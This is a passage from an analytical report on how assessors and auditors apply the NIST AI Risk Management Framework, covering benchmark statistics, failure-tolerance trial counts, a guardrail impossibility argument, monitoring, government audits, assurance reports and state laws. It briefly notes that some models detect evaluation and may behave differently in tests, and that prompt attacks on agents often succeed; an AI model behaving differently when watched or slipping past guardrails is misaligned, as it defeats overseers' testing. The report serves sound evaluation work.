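Most AI testing is simpler than ARIA. A developer runs a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, and a program marks the answers. Draft AI 800-2 covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still linked to the initial draft in its guide to automated evaluations. That guide excludes red teaming. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which an auditor most needs to reach a conclusion.

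AI 800-3 deals with one part of interpretation. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a bank requires its chatbot to answer at least 88% of loan questions correctly. The chatbot gets 180 out of 200 right and always gives the same answer to the same question. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, so one assessor passes it. Another treats the 200 questions as a sample of what customers might ask and calculates a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. The second assessor doesn't pass the chatbot because the interval can't rule out an accuracy below 88%.

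Both assessors' arithmetic is correct. NIST found the same problem in real data, where some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It asks evaluators to state which of the two they are measuring and to disclose their assumptions. If the assessors did that, a reader could see why they disagreed, but the bank would still need to specify which accuracy its minimum applies to.

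The publication also offers a more complex method, generalised linear mixed models, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. It usually gives narrower margins of error than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also show how much failure comes from inconsistency between runs and how much from some questions being harder than others. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent from run to run, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Where a system fails the same questions every time, an assessor learns little by repeating them and should try new ones.

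### How many trials a tolerance needs

MEASURE 2.6 requires, among other things, that remaining risk stay within tolerance. Suppose the maker of the patient-ranking tool tolerates underrating 0.5% of emergencies. An assessor enters 300 independently chosen emergency cases, and the tool ranks every one correctly. A tool that underrates nearly 1% of emergencies would still rank all 300 correctly 5% of the time, so the result doesn't clearly show that the tool is within tolerance.

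If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The 300 trials therefore support a tolerance of 1% but not one of 0.5%, which needs about twice as many:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.005) ≈ 597.6, so 598 trials without a failure

At 95% confidence, a company needs 2,995 clean trials to show that it meets a tolerance of 0.1%. The AI RMF doesn't set the confidence level, so assessors have to choose one. For a tolerance of 0.5%, 460 clean trials are enough at 90% confidence, but 598 are needed at 95%. Two assessors with the same 500 clean trials could therefore disagree about whether the company had shown that it met its limit.

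Good systems also often fail a test that allows no failures. If the tool actually underrates only 0.1% of emergencies, a fifth of what the company tolerates, it has a 55% chance of getting through 598 cases without a failure. Two assessors who each drew their own 598 cases would reach opposite results about half the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is more reliable. With 2,000 cases and up to four failures allowed, the same tool would pass about 95% of the time, and the assessors would disagree only about 10% of the time. A tool at the 0.5% limit would still have less than a 5% chance of passing.

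All of this depends on the trials being independent. If an assessor enters 30 cases ten times each and the tool treats a repeated case the same way every time, the 300 results contain no more information than 30 would. The upper bound is then about 9.5%, nearly twenty times the company's tolerance.

### One tolerance, opposite results

Two assessors can agree on the sample size, the confidence level and the 0.5% tolerance and still disagree about the tool. In each row below, both assessors run 598 trials, and the results are invented.

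| What differs | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Uses adult patients only and finds no failures | Includes children and finds 12 failures, all of them children |
| Definition of failure | Counts emergencies that the tool sends to the waiting room and finds none | Also counts emergencies that it ranks one level too low and finds nine |
| Prompts | Types patients' symptoms in full sentences and finds no failures | Types them in the abbreviations that nurses use and finds 15 |

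The first assessor can report each time that the tool is within tolerance, and the second can report a failure rate of 1.5% to 2.5%. In the second row, both may be using the same 598 results. More trials would make each assessor more certain but would not reduce the difference between their answers.

ARIA shows how much definitions matter. NIST counts a rule as broken when an application either releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. A chatbot that refused half of all harmless questions would therefore do badly, though an assessor who counted only harmful answers might give it a perfect score. Annotators also couldn't always tell whether a rule had been broken. In cases that an earlier answer hadn't already settled, they chose "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741, or 15%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, how an assessor treats unclear cases could easily decide the result.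 If six of the 598 trials were unclear and the rest were clean, an assessor who counted the unclear ones as failures would report a rate of 1%, and one who set them aside would report zero.

### What the June 2026 proof means for security tests

In June 2026, NIST publicised a mathematical argument by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every malicious prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a system from doing what its operator has forbidden. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is about the limits of what a finite set of rules can prove.

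The proof treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. An operator's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. For a large number n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

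Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches all prompts and proofs and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Apart from fixed instructions, this program only needs to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the whole program is much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

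Vassilev infers that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails. The theorem doesn't prove this, because its unverifiable truths concern the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could output it. For example, a system that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would let no attack through. Experience supports the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded at a near-perfect rate, and notes that nobody could test every prompt that fits into a modern model.

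An auditor who tests a system once can therefore conclude only that a given version resisted a stated number of attacks, made in a stated way, on a stated date, not that the system is secure against all malicious prompts. The theorem doesn't rule out a tolerance above zero, because it shows only that unverifiable cases exist, not how common they are. But attackers don't pick prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 works, a test of 598 random prompts will find no working prompt 94% of the time, while an attacker who finds one can reuse and share it.

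NIST recommends constant red teaming, frequent updates to guardrails, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly after a successful attack. An auditor can check all three over a period, for example by counting the new attacks the red team found in six months and measuring how long each took to fix. MEASURE 2.7 requires none of this, and one old test could satisfy its wording even after the model and its guardrails had changed.

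Auditors could compare the scope of red-team tests more easily if red teams used the same names for attacks. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy on 9 November that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments due by 18 December. Two red teams could use it to show which types of attack each had tried, but it wouldn't determine how hard they should try.

### Monitoring without a standard

Continuous monitoring would help with the gaps that a single test leaves, and MEASURE 2.4 already requires organisations to monitor systems in production. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with staff from federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They describe best practices and validated methods as nascent, and one participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring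 against".

An assessor of MEASURE 2.4 would need several of the missing pieces. Participants asked how to set a baseline for normal performance and how far a system can depart from it before somebody should act. They also asked how often to monitor, and whether "continuous" is meant literally. Even with answers to these questions, a hospital may not know in time whether its tool was right, because labels for real cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the tool ranks a patient as low priority and she goes home, the hospital may never learn that she had a heart attack.

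Monitoring can also show whether test results carry over to ordinary use. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, so they may behave differently in tests. If they do, even thousands of trials without a failure could give a misleading upper bound on the failure rate. Logs of real use would be better evidence, but they may contain personal data that the company can't legally share with an auditor.

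Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not test any monitoring method, so their work is better evidence that practitioners lack a common standard than of what that standard should be. They also leave open how monitoring relates to auditing. Until somebody settles the baselines and thresholds, two assessors could easily agree that a hospital monitors its tool but disagree about whether it does so well enough to notice a problem.

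### Shared records, blind tests and customised tests

NIST's documentation templates may do the most to make assessors agree, because they could settle how much detail a record needs under MEASURE 2.1. ANSI, which coordinates US voluntary standards, reports in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that the draft proposes templates for describing datasets and models consistently and comparably. If an assessor and a company agreed to use a template as the criterion, the assessor could check for blank fields. A complete form could still describe a poor test, but other experts would at least have the information to criticise it.

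The templates are the first document in a NIST pilot called Zero Drafts. After more public comment, NIST plans to give the final draft to a standards organisation, which may develop it into a voluntary standard. NIST also took comments until September 2025 on its outline for a Zero Draft on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An auditor could cite a finished standard more confidently than a draft that NIST might rewrite.

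On 27 July, Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported the launch of the AI Technology Evaluation, a testing programme that addresses a different problem. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so that its score reflects memory more than ability. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST will keep its test data hidden from models in advance. The programme will start with large vision language models, which work with images as well as text. Every model would take the same test, so results should be easier to compare than those of two companies that wrote their own. But a hospital that built a tool on one of these models would still need to test the tool, since its instructions, data and users could all change how the model performs.

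NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to develop assessments "customized to their needs". This is sensible for a company that wants to learn about its own system, because a test of meal planning is of little use to a maker of legal software. But a reader who wants to compare two companies has the same problem as with self-written profiles, because each company may have used different tests.

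### What guidance can and can't settle

NIST could standardise much of the assessment of the patient-ranking tool without knowing anything about hospitals. It could require assessors to define failure before testing, draw cases at random from a stated population, count unclear results as failures and report the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Their reports could also have to name the version tested and list every run, including those with poor results. Assessors who followed these rules and got the same results would calculate the same number, and readers would know how uncertain it was.

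The rules wouldn't show whether a 0.5% failure rate is acceptable. At a hospital with 20,000 emergencies a year, that rate means 100 patients rated too low. Even if nurses alone would do worse, a patients' group might argue that the hospital should hire more nurses, or that the limit should be lower for children. Better statistics would help people discuss this but wouldn't settle it. In its promised guidance on tolerances, NIST could usefully advise organisations to set the limit before testing and to consult the people at risk, but the organisation, an industry or a regulator would still have to choose the number.

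General guidance also cannot determine whether a test resembles the way people will use a system. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations assess how well measurements from one setting apply to another, and it warns that current AI systems often transfer poorly outside the setting they were developed in. An assessor can check that a company considered this. To judge whether the company reached the right answer, the assessor has to know the setting, for example that a hospital using the system treats many elderly patients or that its nurses type in abbreviations.

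### The evaluation that NIST promised

Better measurement of AI systems doesn't show that the AI RMF makes them safer. In the Roadmap, NIST said it would work with users of the framework and specialists in programme evaluation to "capture, evaluate, and share insights" about the framework's use, and that the results would contribute to revisions of version 1.0. None of the eight publications and programmes in the first table evaluates the framework, although NIST is already revising it.

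Collecting users' experiences would show whether they find the framework helpful, but not whether organisations that meet an outcome have safer systems than those that don't. Comparing the two groups could mislead, because careful organisations might be more likely both to adopt the framework and to have safe systems. Researchers should therefore also follow the same organisations before and after they adopt it.

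They would also need reliable records of failures. Participants in the monitoring workshops told Rao and colleagues that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Each existing database uses its own criteria. A company that started monitoring its systems properly under MEASURE 2.4 would probably discover and report more failures, so the framework could appear to have made its systems less safe if incidents were simply counted.

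## Audits and assurance reports that have used the framework

Government auditors have begun to examine how public bodies manage AI, and accounting firms sell assurance on the same subject. Both refer to the AI RMF, but mostly as background or as a source of topics. Audits that report results for individual subcategories are hard to find, and the auditors in several recent government reviews took their main criteria from other documents.

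### Eighty-two uses of AI at the Department of Agriculture

The US Department of Agriculture's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published one of the more detailed government reviews, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Between July 2025 and March 2026, inspectors interviewed officials, read policies and examined all 82 working uses of AI in the department's 2024 inventory. They judged the department mainly against its own security rules and M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum in which OMB told agencies how to govern AI. They also reviewed NIST standards, but none of their findings cites an AI RMF outcome.

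The inspectors marked the department yes or no on seven requirements from the memorandum, and it met four. For example, it had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy, but it had no policy on generative AI. The table compares four of these results with the nearest AI RMF outcomes. The inspectors did not make this comparison.

| What the inspectors found | Nearest outcome | How the outcome differs |
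|---|---|---|
| The department published its yearly inventory, but nobody could verify that it was complete | GOVERN 1.6, on mechanisms for an inventory | It doesn't specify a yearly or a complete inventory |
| 73 of the 82 uses began without an authorisation to operate | MANAGE 1.1, on whether to proceed | It also covers whether the system achieves its purpose |
| For eight sampled uses, the department had not performed or documented the required check for high impact | MAP 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts | It has no "high-impact" category |
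| The department missed the December 2025 deadline for a generative AI policy | GOVERN 1.4, on risk management policies | It has no deadline |

Another team would almost certainly reach the same results on most of these points. An authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal decision to let a system run, and inspectors can look for it in the department's tracking system. Nine of the 82 uses had one, but two of these lacked required documents, so only seven were fully in order. The count helps show how the department manages security. But an authorisation records that somebody accepted the risks, so finding one for every use would not have shown that the systems were safe.

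The inventory result would be harder to reproduce under the AI RMF. The department asks the people in charge of each AI use to report it once a year, and the inspectors objected that this could miss unreported tools. They still marked the department compliant with the OMB memorandum because it had published an inventory. On the same facts, one assessor of GOVERN 1.6 might accept the yearly request as a "mechanism", while another might reject it because it could miss tools.

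The inspectors used their judgement to choose eight uses whose descriptions suggested a serious effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Another team might have chosen a different eight, but that matters little when the department has no reviews to show. The choice will matter more in a future inspection, because the department has agreed to assess the impact of every AI use with an OMB template, and inspectors will have to judge whether staff filled it in correctly. Inspectors can easily agree that a form is missing, but they may disagree about whether a completed form underestimates a system's effect on farmers who apply for loans.

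However, the department can close that recommendation just by supplying a copy of the template and the published regulation that requires it. It can also close the other three with documents, such as a purchasing checklist that should catch new AI tools. This is normal practice for tracking recommendations, but it means that a "closed" recommendation shows only that the department has created a process. Someone would have to find out later whether staff use the checklist, and whether they also use free AI tools that never go through purchasing.

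### A city audited against its own policy

The Fort Worth Department of Internal Audit's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) compared the Texas city's use of AI with the city's own AI policy. Of the 27 departments surveyed, 18 used AI, five said they didn't and four didn't reply. Staff used it for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and transcribing and translating emergency calls. The auditors found no exceptions to the policy.

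The auditors also concluded from questions, observation and demonstrations by employees that staff check AI output for accuracy. A demonstration shows that an employee knows how to check a chatbot's answer, but it is weaker evidence of what the employee does in routine work, since most people are more careful when an auditor is watching. They could have taken 50 finished documents at random and looked for errors that a proper check would have caught.

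The city replaced the 2023 version of its policy in December 2025, but employees could still find the old version in February 2026. The new version no longer said that it covered contractors, although officials told the auditors that it did cover them. The city's AI Governance Board and AI Review Committee first met in the month the audit came out, so the auditors could confirm that both existed but had almost no record of how they worked.

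An AI RMF outcome could have improved this audit even without a pass mark. The auditors found no staff in the sampled departments using AI with confidential or health information. They added that the police and emergency departments have to handle such information, and that both use an AI platform for emergency calls. MEASURE 2.10 requires an organisation to examine and document the privacy risks of an AI system, so an assessor would have asked to see that examination for the platform. The published results don't describe any such examination. Assessors might have disagreed about whether a privacy review was good enough, but they would have noticed if there was none.

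### Different benchmarks for different agencies

Testing an agency against its own promises can penalise it for setting ambitious goals. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security identified 20 areas for improvement in the department's AI governance, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The findings rested mainly on the department's failure to carry out parts of its own 2020 AI strategy. A department without a strategy would have given its inspectors less to criticise, so the number of findings is a poor basis for comparing departments.

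GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on how the Defense Department oversees responsible use of AI, also started from the department's own guidance. The department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO recommended that the department's chief AI officer define roles, responsibilities and a meeting frequency for the forum where officials resolve problems with responsible AI. This recommendation is more specific than GOVERN 2.1, which covers roles and responsibilities but doesn't mention meetings. A later auditor could easily check whether the forum had met on schedule, but would need more than the calendar to tell whether it had resolved any problems.

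The labels in follow-up audits are also vague. Smart Cities Dive reported that in one such audit, the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had "partially implemented" all three recommendations from a 2023 audit of its AI governance. Among other things, the city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its work on monitoring accuracy and bias. Readers need these details because the label alone could mean that the city had barely started or nearly finished.

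An audit at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) may give the AI RMF a larger role. The HHS Office of Inspector General announced its *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in July and listed the framework among "Federal requirements" in the announcement. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025) describes the framework as guidance, which is closer to NIST's description of it as voluntary.

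Auditors can report an unmet outcome as a failure to comply only if the framework is a requirement for HHS. If it is guidance, the department may have had good reason to leave the outcome out, and auditors can only recommend it. A law, an order or the department's own policy could make the framework binding, and the auditors would need to identify which one did. They would also need to choose outcomes to test, because the announcement mentions only broad principles such as fairness and transparency. They could draw the tests from GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework, which the Interior inspector general discusses alongside the AI RMF. GAO wrote it partly for auditors and included suggested audit procedures.

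Auditors need to know what counts as an AI system before they can apply any criteria. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023) found that the agency had three similar but not identical definitions of AI. A program that predicts when a pump will fail might be AI under one definition and ordinary statistics under another. Two assessors using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether an inventory of AI systems was complete, even if they agreed about what each program does.

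A published inventory may also omit many AI uses. The US tax agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Of these, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, so the public could see at most 61, or 48%. An auditor with access to the full list could at least report how many uses the public list omits, even if the agency had to keep their names secret.

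### San José scores itself on all 72 outcomes

The City of San José, California, applied every subcategory in a self-assessment that it wrote partly to give NIST feedback on version 1.0. It graded each outcome from 1, for no action yet, to 4, for an established practice that is constantly improving. The averages were 2.8 for MAP, 2.3 for both GOVERN and MANAGE, and 1.7 for MEASURE.

The city said its MEASURE score was low partly because some outcomes concern developing AI models, and it buys most of its systems. Scoring outcomes that don't apply can pull down the average. Suppose seven of the 22 MEASURE outcomes didn't apply to a buyer and each got a 1. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 2.0, with no change in what the city does. But allowing exclusions creates a temptation to leave out outcomes that do apply, as the section on wording explained, so an assessor would want to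 see both averages and the list of exclusions.

San José found the exercise tedious and complained that many outcomes seemed redundant or vague. For example, it considered the difference between MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 too subtle to matter and gave the two virtually the same rating and comments. In version 1.0, however, MEASURE 1.1 is about choosing ways to measure the most significant risks, while MEASURE 2.2 is about evaluations that involve human subjects. The city also described MAP 5.1 as a long list of technical mechanisms and tests, though that outcome concerns the likelihood and size of a system's impacts.

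The city may have mixed up some numbers or been thinking of the Playbook's longer lists of suggestions. An outsider who received only the four averages could not notice the discrepancy. If the city wrote a reason beside each of the 72 scores, an auditor could see which outcome it thought it was grading.

The assessment was still useful to San José because it exposed gaps in staff training, user feedback and the testing of systems already in use, and the city planned work on all of them. The city knew what the rough score of 1.7 for MEASURE was based on, so it could act on it even if another assessor would have scored the function differently.

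### How accountants can lack criteria and still do the work

AICPA (2025) and its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada, produced a series of papers on AI, including one on accountants' role in AI assurance. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises the joint work. The two bodies named the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles to AI assurance. They noted that people want AI to be explainable and fair, but that without such criteria any conclusion about those qualities is open to individual interpretation.

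*A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article by an AICPA employee, seems to contradict this. It states that auditors can evaluate an AI system against a framework such as the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. But it also quotes Richard Jackson, who leads work on AI assurance at the accounting firm EY, as saying that auditors who look to such frameworks "will need to supplement or augment them". Jackson gives the example that people tolerate much less error from an AI system that performs heart surgery than from one that books holidays.

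An auditor can therefore use the AI RMF to decide what to examine, but someone must then add criteria precise enough for the auditor to give an opinion. For MEASURE 2.4, which covers monitoring a system in production, the maker of the patient-ranking tool might write this criterion: "Every week, we compare the tool's rankings with patients' final diagnoses. If the tool underrated more than 1% of emergencies, a named manager decides within two working days whether to withdraw it."

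An accountant can examine a year of such reviews. If the company did 50 out of 52, the accountant has to judge whether the two missing weeks are material. Two weeks in which nothing changed might not be, but the two weeks after a major update probably would be. The accountant might then issue an opinion that the company met its criterion in all material respects. That opinion covers only the company's criterion, not the whole of MEASURE 2.4, so describing it on a website as "independently assessed against the NIST AI RMF" would mislead most readers.

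According to Accounting Today, the joint paper lets the company being examined, or whoever commissions the work, choose the criteria. Danielle Supkis Cheek, who oversees AI and assurance at the software company Caseware, told the Journal of Accountancy that a vendor must first work out its own risks, which later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". One weakness is that a company that sells CV-screening software might offer criteria on bias by sex and leave out age, where its results are worse.

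The main protection against this is the accountant's duty to reject incomplete criteria, but it works only if the accountant knows enough about hiring software to notice that the criteria leave out age. The joint paper says some teams will probably need data scientists or AI engineers. A specialist in employment discrimination might be more useful here, because the omission has nothing to do with the code.

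Changes to a system create a second difficulty, which better criteria only partly solve. Suppose the CV software is updated every month. An accuracy test in January describes the January version, which the vendor will have replaced 11 times by December. An examination of the vendor's process for testing updates would stay relevant longer but show less about any one version. Accounting Today reports that the joint paper discusses periods of perhaps six months or a year, chosen by the company. An accountant would need to watch for a company that chose the six months before a troublesome update.

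Carrie Kostelec, a senior manager at the AICPA, expects engagements about how well a system works to be more likely at AI developers, and engagements at companies that deploy AI to focus more on governance. If she is right, most reports from deployers will concern outcomes in the GOVERN function. These outcomes are often easier to examine, but patients at a hospital that uses an AI tool have more reason to care about how well the tool works there.

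### What customers can buy

Firms already sell several kinds of report in this area. The table shows what a reader could learn from each about the maker of the patient-ranking tool.

| Type of report | What the reader learns | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Three of the 40 hospitals that the accountant checked had no monitoring records | Whether three is too many |
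| Examination against the company's own criteria | The company did its weekly reviews as promised | Whether a 1% limit is strict enough |
| SOC 2 report with added AI criteria | Controls over security and the added AI topics worked over a stated period | Whether the rankings are right, unless an added criterion covers that |
| SOC 3 report | A short public version of the auditor's opinion | Which tests the auditor did and which controls failed |
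| Consultant's evaluation | Whatever the consultant chose to examine | Whether the consultant followed any assurance standard |

KPMG's *Advancing Governance Innovation and Risk Management for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a marketing sheet for federal agencies, offers three kinds of work "using NIST criteria": performance audits, evaluations under the inspectors general's standards, and agreed-upon procedures. It doesn't list the criteria. It suggests questions for agencies, such as which systems belong in the AI inventory and how to monitor them, but leaves the pass marks to each engagement. An agency could buy either a performance audit with conclusions or a list of counts, and describe it as work "using NIST criteria".

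The sheet also shows how quickly criteria for this work can go out of date. It refers to a March 2024 OMB memorandum that sorted AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. GAO reported in 2025 that the president had rescinded the existing executive order on AI that January and that OMB had later issued two new memoranda. One of them, M-25-21, uses the single category "high-impact". An agency that had organised its audit around the old categories would have had to sort its systems again.

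The closest thing to a standard product is the SOC 2 report, which accountants issue on companies that provide services such as cloud storage. It covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company can also ask the auditor to include extra criteria, so it could add some it derived from the AI RMF. The Journal of Accountancy predicts that AI engagements will resemble these reports, and quotes Supkis Cheek as saying that most people who present results to customers borrow from the SOC format.

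A customer who receives a SOC 2 report that mentions the AI RMF should check where the framework appears in it. If the auditor examined the added AI RMF criteria, the opinion covers them. But a SOC 2 report can also end with a section of information from the company that the auditor did not examine. A company could put a table there that matches its security controls to the 72 subcategories. Because the table would be in the same document as the auditor's opinion, a hurried buyer might assume that the auditor had checked every row.

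HITRUST, a certification organisation that began in health care, sells an assessment of AI risk management that draws partly on the AI RMF, and a separate security certification for AI systems. These are closer to a fixed test because HITRUST writes the requirements instead of each supplier, so suppliers' results should be easier to compare. A hospital still couldn't tell from a security certificate whether the tool ranks heart attacks correctly.

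### COSO's alternative

Accountants may prefer criteria they already know. COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and auditing bodies including the AICPA, publishes the framework that most US listed companies use to assess their controls over financial reporting. In February 2026 it issued guidance on internal control over generative AI, which gives companies and their auditors another source of criteria.

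COSO's framework has a rule for reaching an overall conclusion. The framework consists of five components, such as risk assessment and monitoring, with 17 principles under them. Internal control is effective only if every component and every relevant principle is present and working, and the components work together. A company with no monitoring therefore can't pass, however good its training is. The AI RMF has no equivalent rule for its 72 outcomes, so one assessor might excuse a missing outcome that another considers grounds for failure.

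Auditors must still judge whether a principle is "present and working", but they have applied these principles to financial controls for years and can compare a new case with many old ones. This experience would help most when a bank uses a chatbot to draft part of its accounts, because the objective is accurate accounts and accounting rules set outside the bank define what accurate means.

COSO's framework would help less with the patient-ranking tool. Internal control is meant to achieve objectives that management chooses. If the company's objective is to rank every patient within two seconds, it could have effective controls over a tool that meets the time limit but ranks patients badly. An auditor could object that the objective ignores safety, but would need another source to determine how safe the tool should be. The AI RMF at least lists safety, fairness and privacy as things to consider.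 A company could sensibly use NIST's outcomes to choose its objectives and COSO's principles to check that it has controls for each one.

### Audits of the leading AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes a much more demanding kind of audit, in which outside auditors would have deep access to the non-public information of the companies that build the most advanced models. It defines four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor.

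A higher level should give a reader more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. A developer could undergo the most thorough audit available and still get a very poor result. A phrase like "audited against the AI RMF" does not distinguish between how thorough the audit was and what the auditor found, but the level describes only the thoroughness.

The proposal lets auditors define criteria. This is useful when models change every few months, because an auditor who discovers a new danger doesn't have to wait for a standards committee. But two auditors working at the same level could hold developers to different standards. One might require a developer to stop a release if outside experts can bypass its safeguards within ten hours, while another might allow the release with extra monitoring. If auditors published their criteria with each result, readers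 could see the difference.

The AI RMF could help such an auditor plan the company-wide part of the audit. The GOVERN outcomes cover who is responsible for risk, how staff raise concerns and what happens when a supplier fails. Deep access would make all of these easier to check. For example, an auditor could read the messages employees sent before a release instead of relying on the company's policy on raising concerns.

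Access would help auditors less with outcomes whose wording sets no standard, such as MEASURE 2.6, because an auditor who knew a system's exact error rate would still have to decide whether the system was safe enough.

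## Laws that give effect to following the framework

When a law rewards a company for following a voluntary framework, somebody has to decide whether it did so closely enough. Texas and Colorado wrote such rewards into AI laws, as Ohio had already done in data security law. The table gives the operative words of the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*.

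| Law | Operative words | Framework | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | "substantially complies with the most recent version" | Generative AI Profile, or another recognised AI framework | No liability for a violation that its own internal review finds |
| Colorado, 2024 (risk programme) | "reasonable considering" the latest version | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | One of several steps towards a presumption of reasonable care |
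| Colorado, 2024 (defence) | "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 together, or an equivalent | A defence for violations it finds and cures |
| Ohio | "reasonably conforms to the current version" | A list of security frameworks | A defence to some lawsuits after a data breach |

Colorado has since replaced its 2024 act, so among these only Texas still ties a defence to an AI framework.

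### The Texas defence

The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as deploying AI to encourage suicide or crime, or with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it could not, and a continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

A company escapes liability if it discovers its violation through feedback, testing, guidelines from state agencies or an internal review. The framework matters only for internal reviews, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the law the same way. So a company whose red team finds the violation doesn't need to follow any framework.

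The defence is also a little odd, because much of the banned conduct requires intent. A company that deliberately built a hiring tool to reject older applicants already knows what it did, so it has nothing to discover. The defence makes more sense if one team built the tool that way without telling management, who learned of it later through an internal review.

In that case, a court would have to decide whether the company "substantially complies" with the Generative AI Profile, a phrase the chapter doesn't define. The profile has 212 suggested actions, all optional. A company could take 193 of them (91%) and still skip all 19 that belong to the four outcomes requiring evidence about the AI system itself. A judge might find substantial compliance by counting actions, but probably not by asking whether the company had tested its hiring tool.

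The law also doesn't specify whether the company had to be following the profile when the violation began, when the review found it or when the case reached court. A company that adopted the profile the week after its review could try to claim the defence.

A company may also rely on another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, and the law doesn't require it to be as demanding as the profile. The AI RMF itself presumably qualifies, which would help the maker of an ordinary credit-scoring model, because many of the profile's actions concern generated content. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* requires courts to read it broadly to promote its purposes, which include advancing responsible AI and protecting individuals. A company would cite the first purpose to argue for a lenient reading, and the attorney general would cite the second to argue for a strict one.

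Courts may get few chances to decide what "substantially complies" means. The law presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, and it gives the company 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected many companies to face regulatory review but few to be punished. The attorney general's staff will probably interpret the phrase most often, in correspondence that other companies may never see.

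### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 act required companies that used high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and education to have a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, the company's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. A court could have weighed the AI RMF along with the other factors, without ruling on any single subcategory.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a programme consistent with the AI RMF as a way to demonstrate reasonable care. To qualify for the repealed act's presumption of reasonable care, a company also had to meet other requirements, including yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers.

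The defence was stricter, because a company that had found and cured a violation also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, unless it relied on an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had designated. An ISO certificate would have been useful evidence of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. Compliance with the AI RMF was much harder to prove, because NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories and leaves precise thresholds to human judgement. A company that had applied 30 subcategories could argue that it had complied because the framework allows selection, and the attorney general could reply that it had ignored the other 42. The act let the attorney general write rules for the defence, which might have settled the matter, but the Texas chapter contains no such power.

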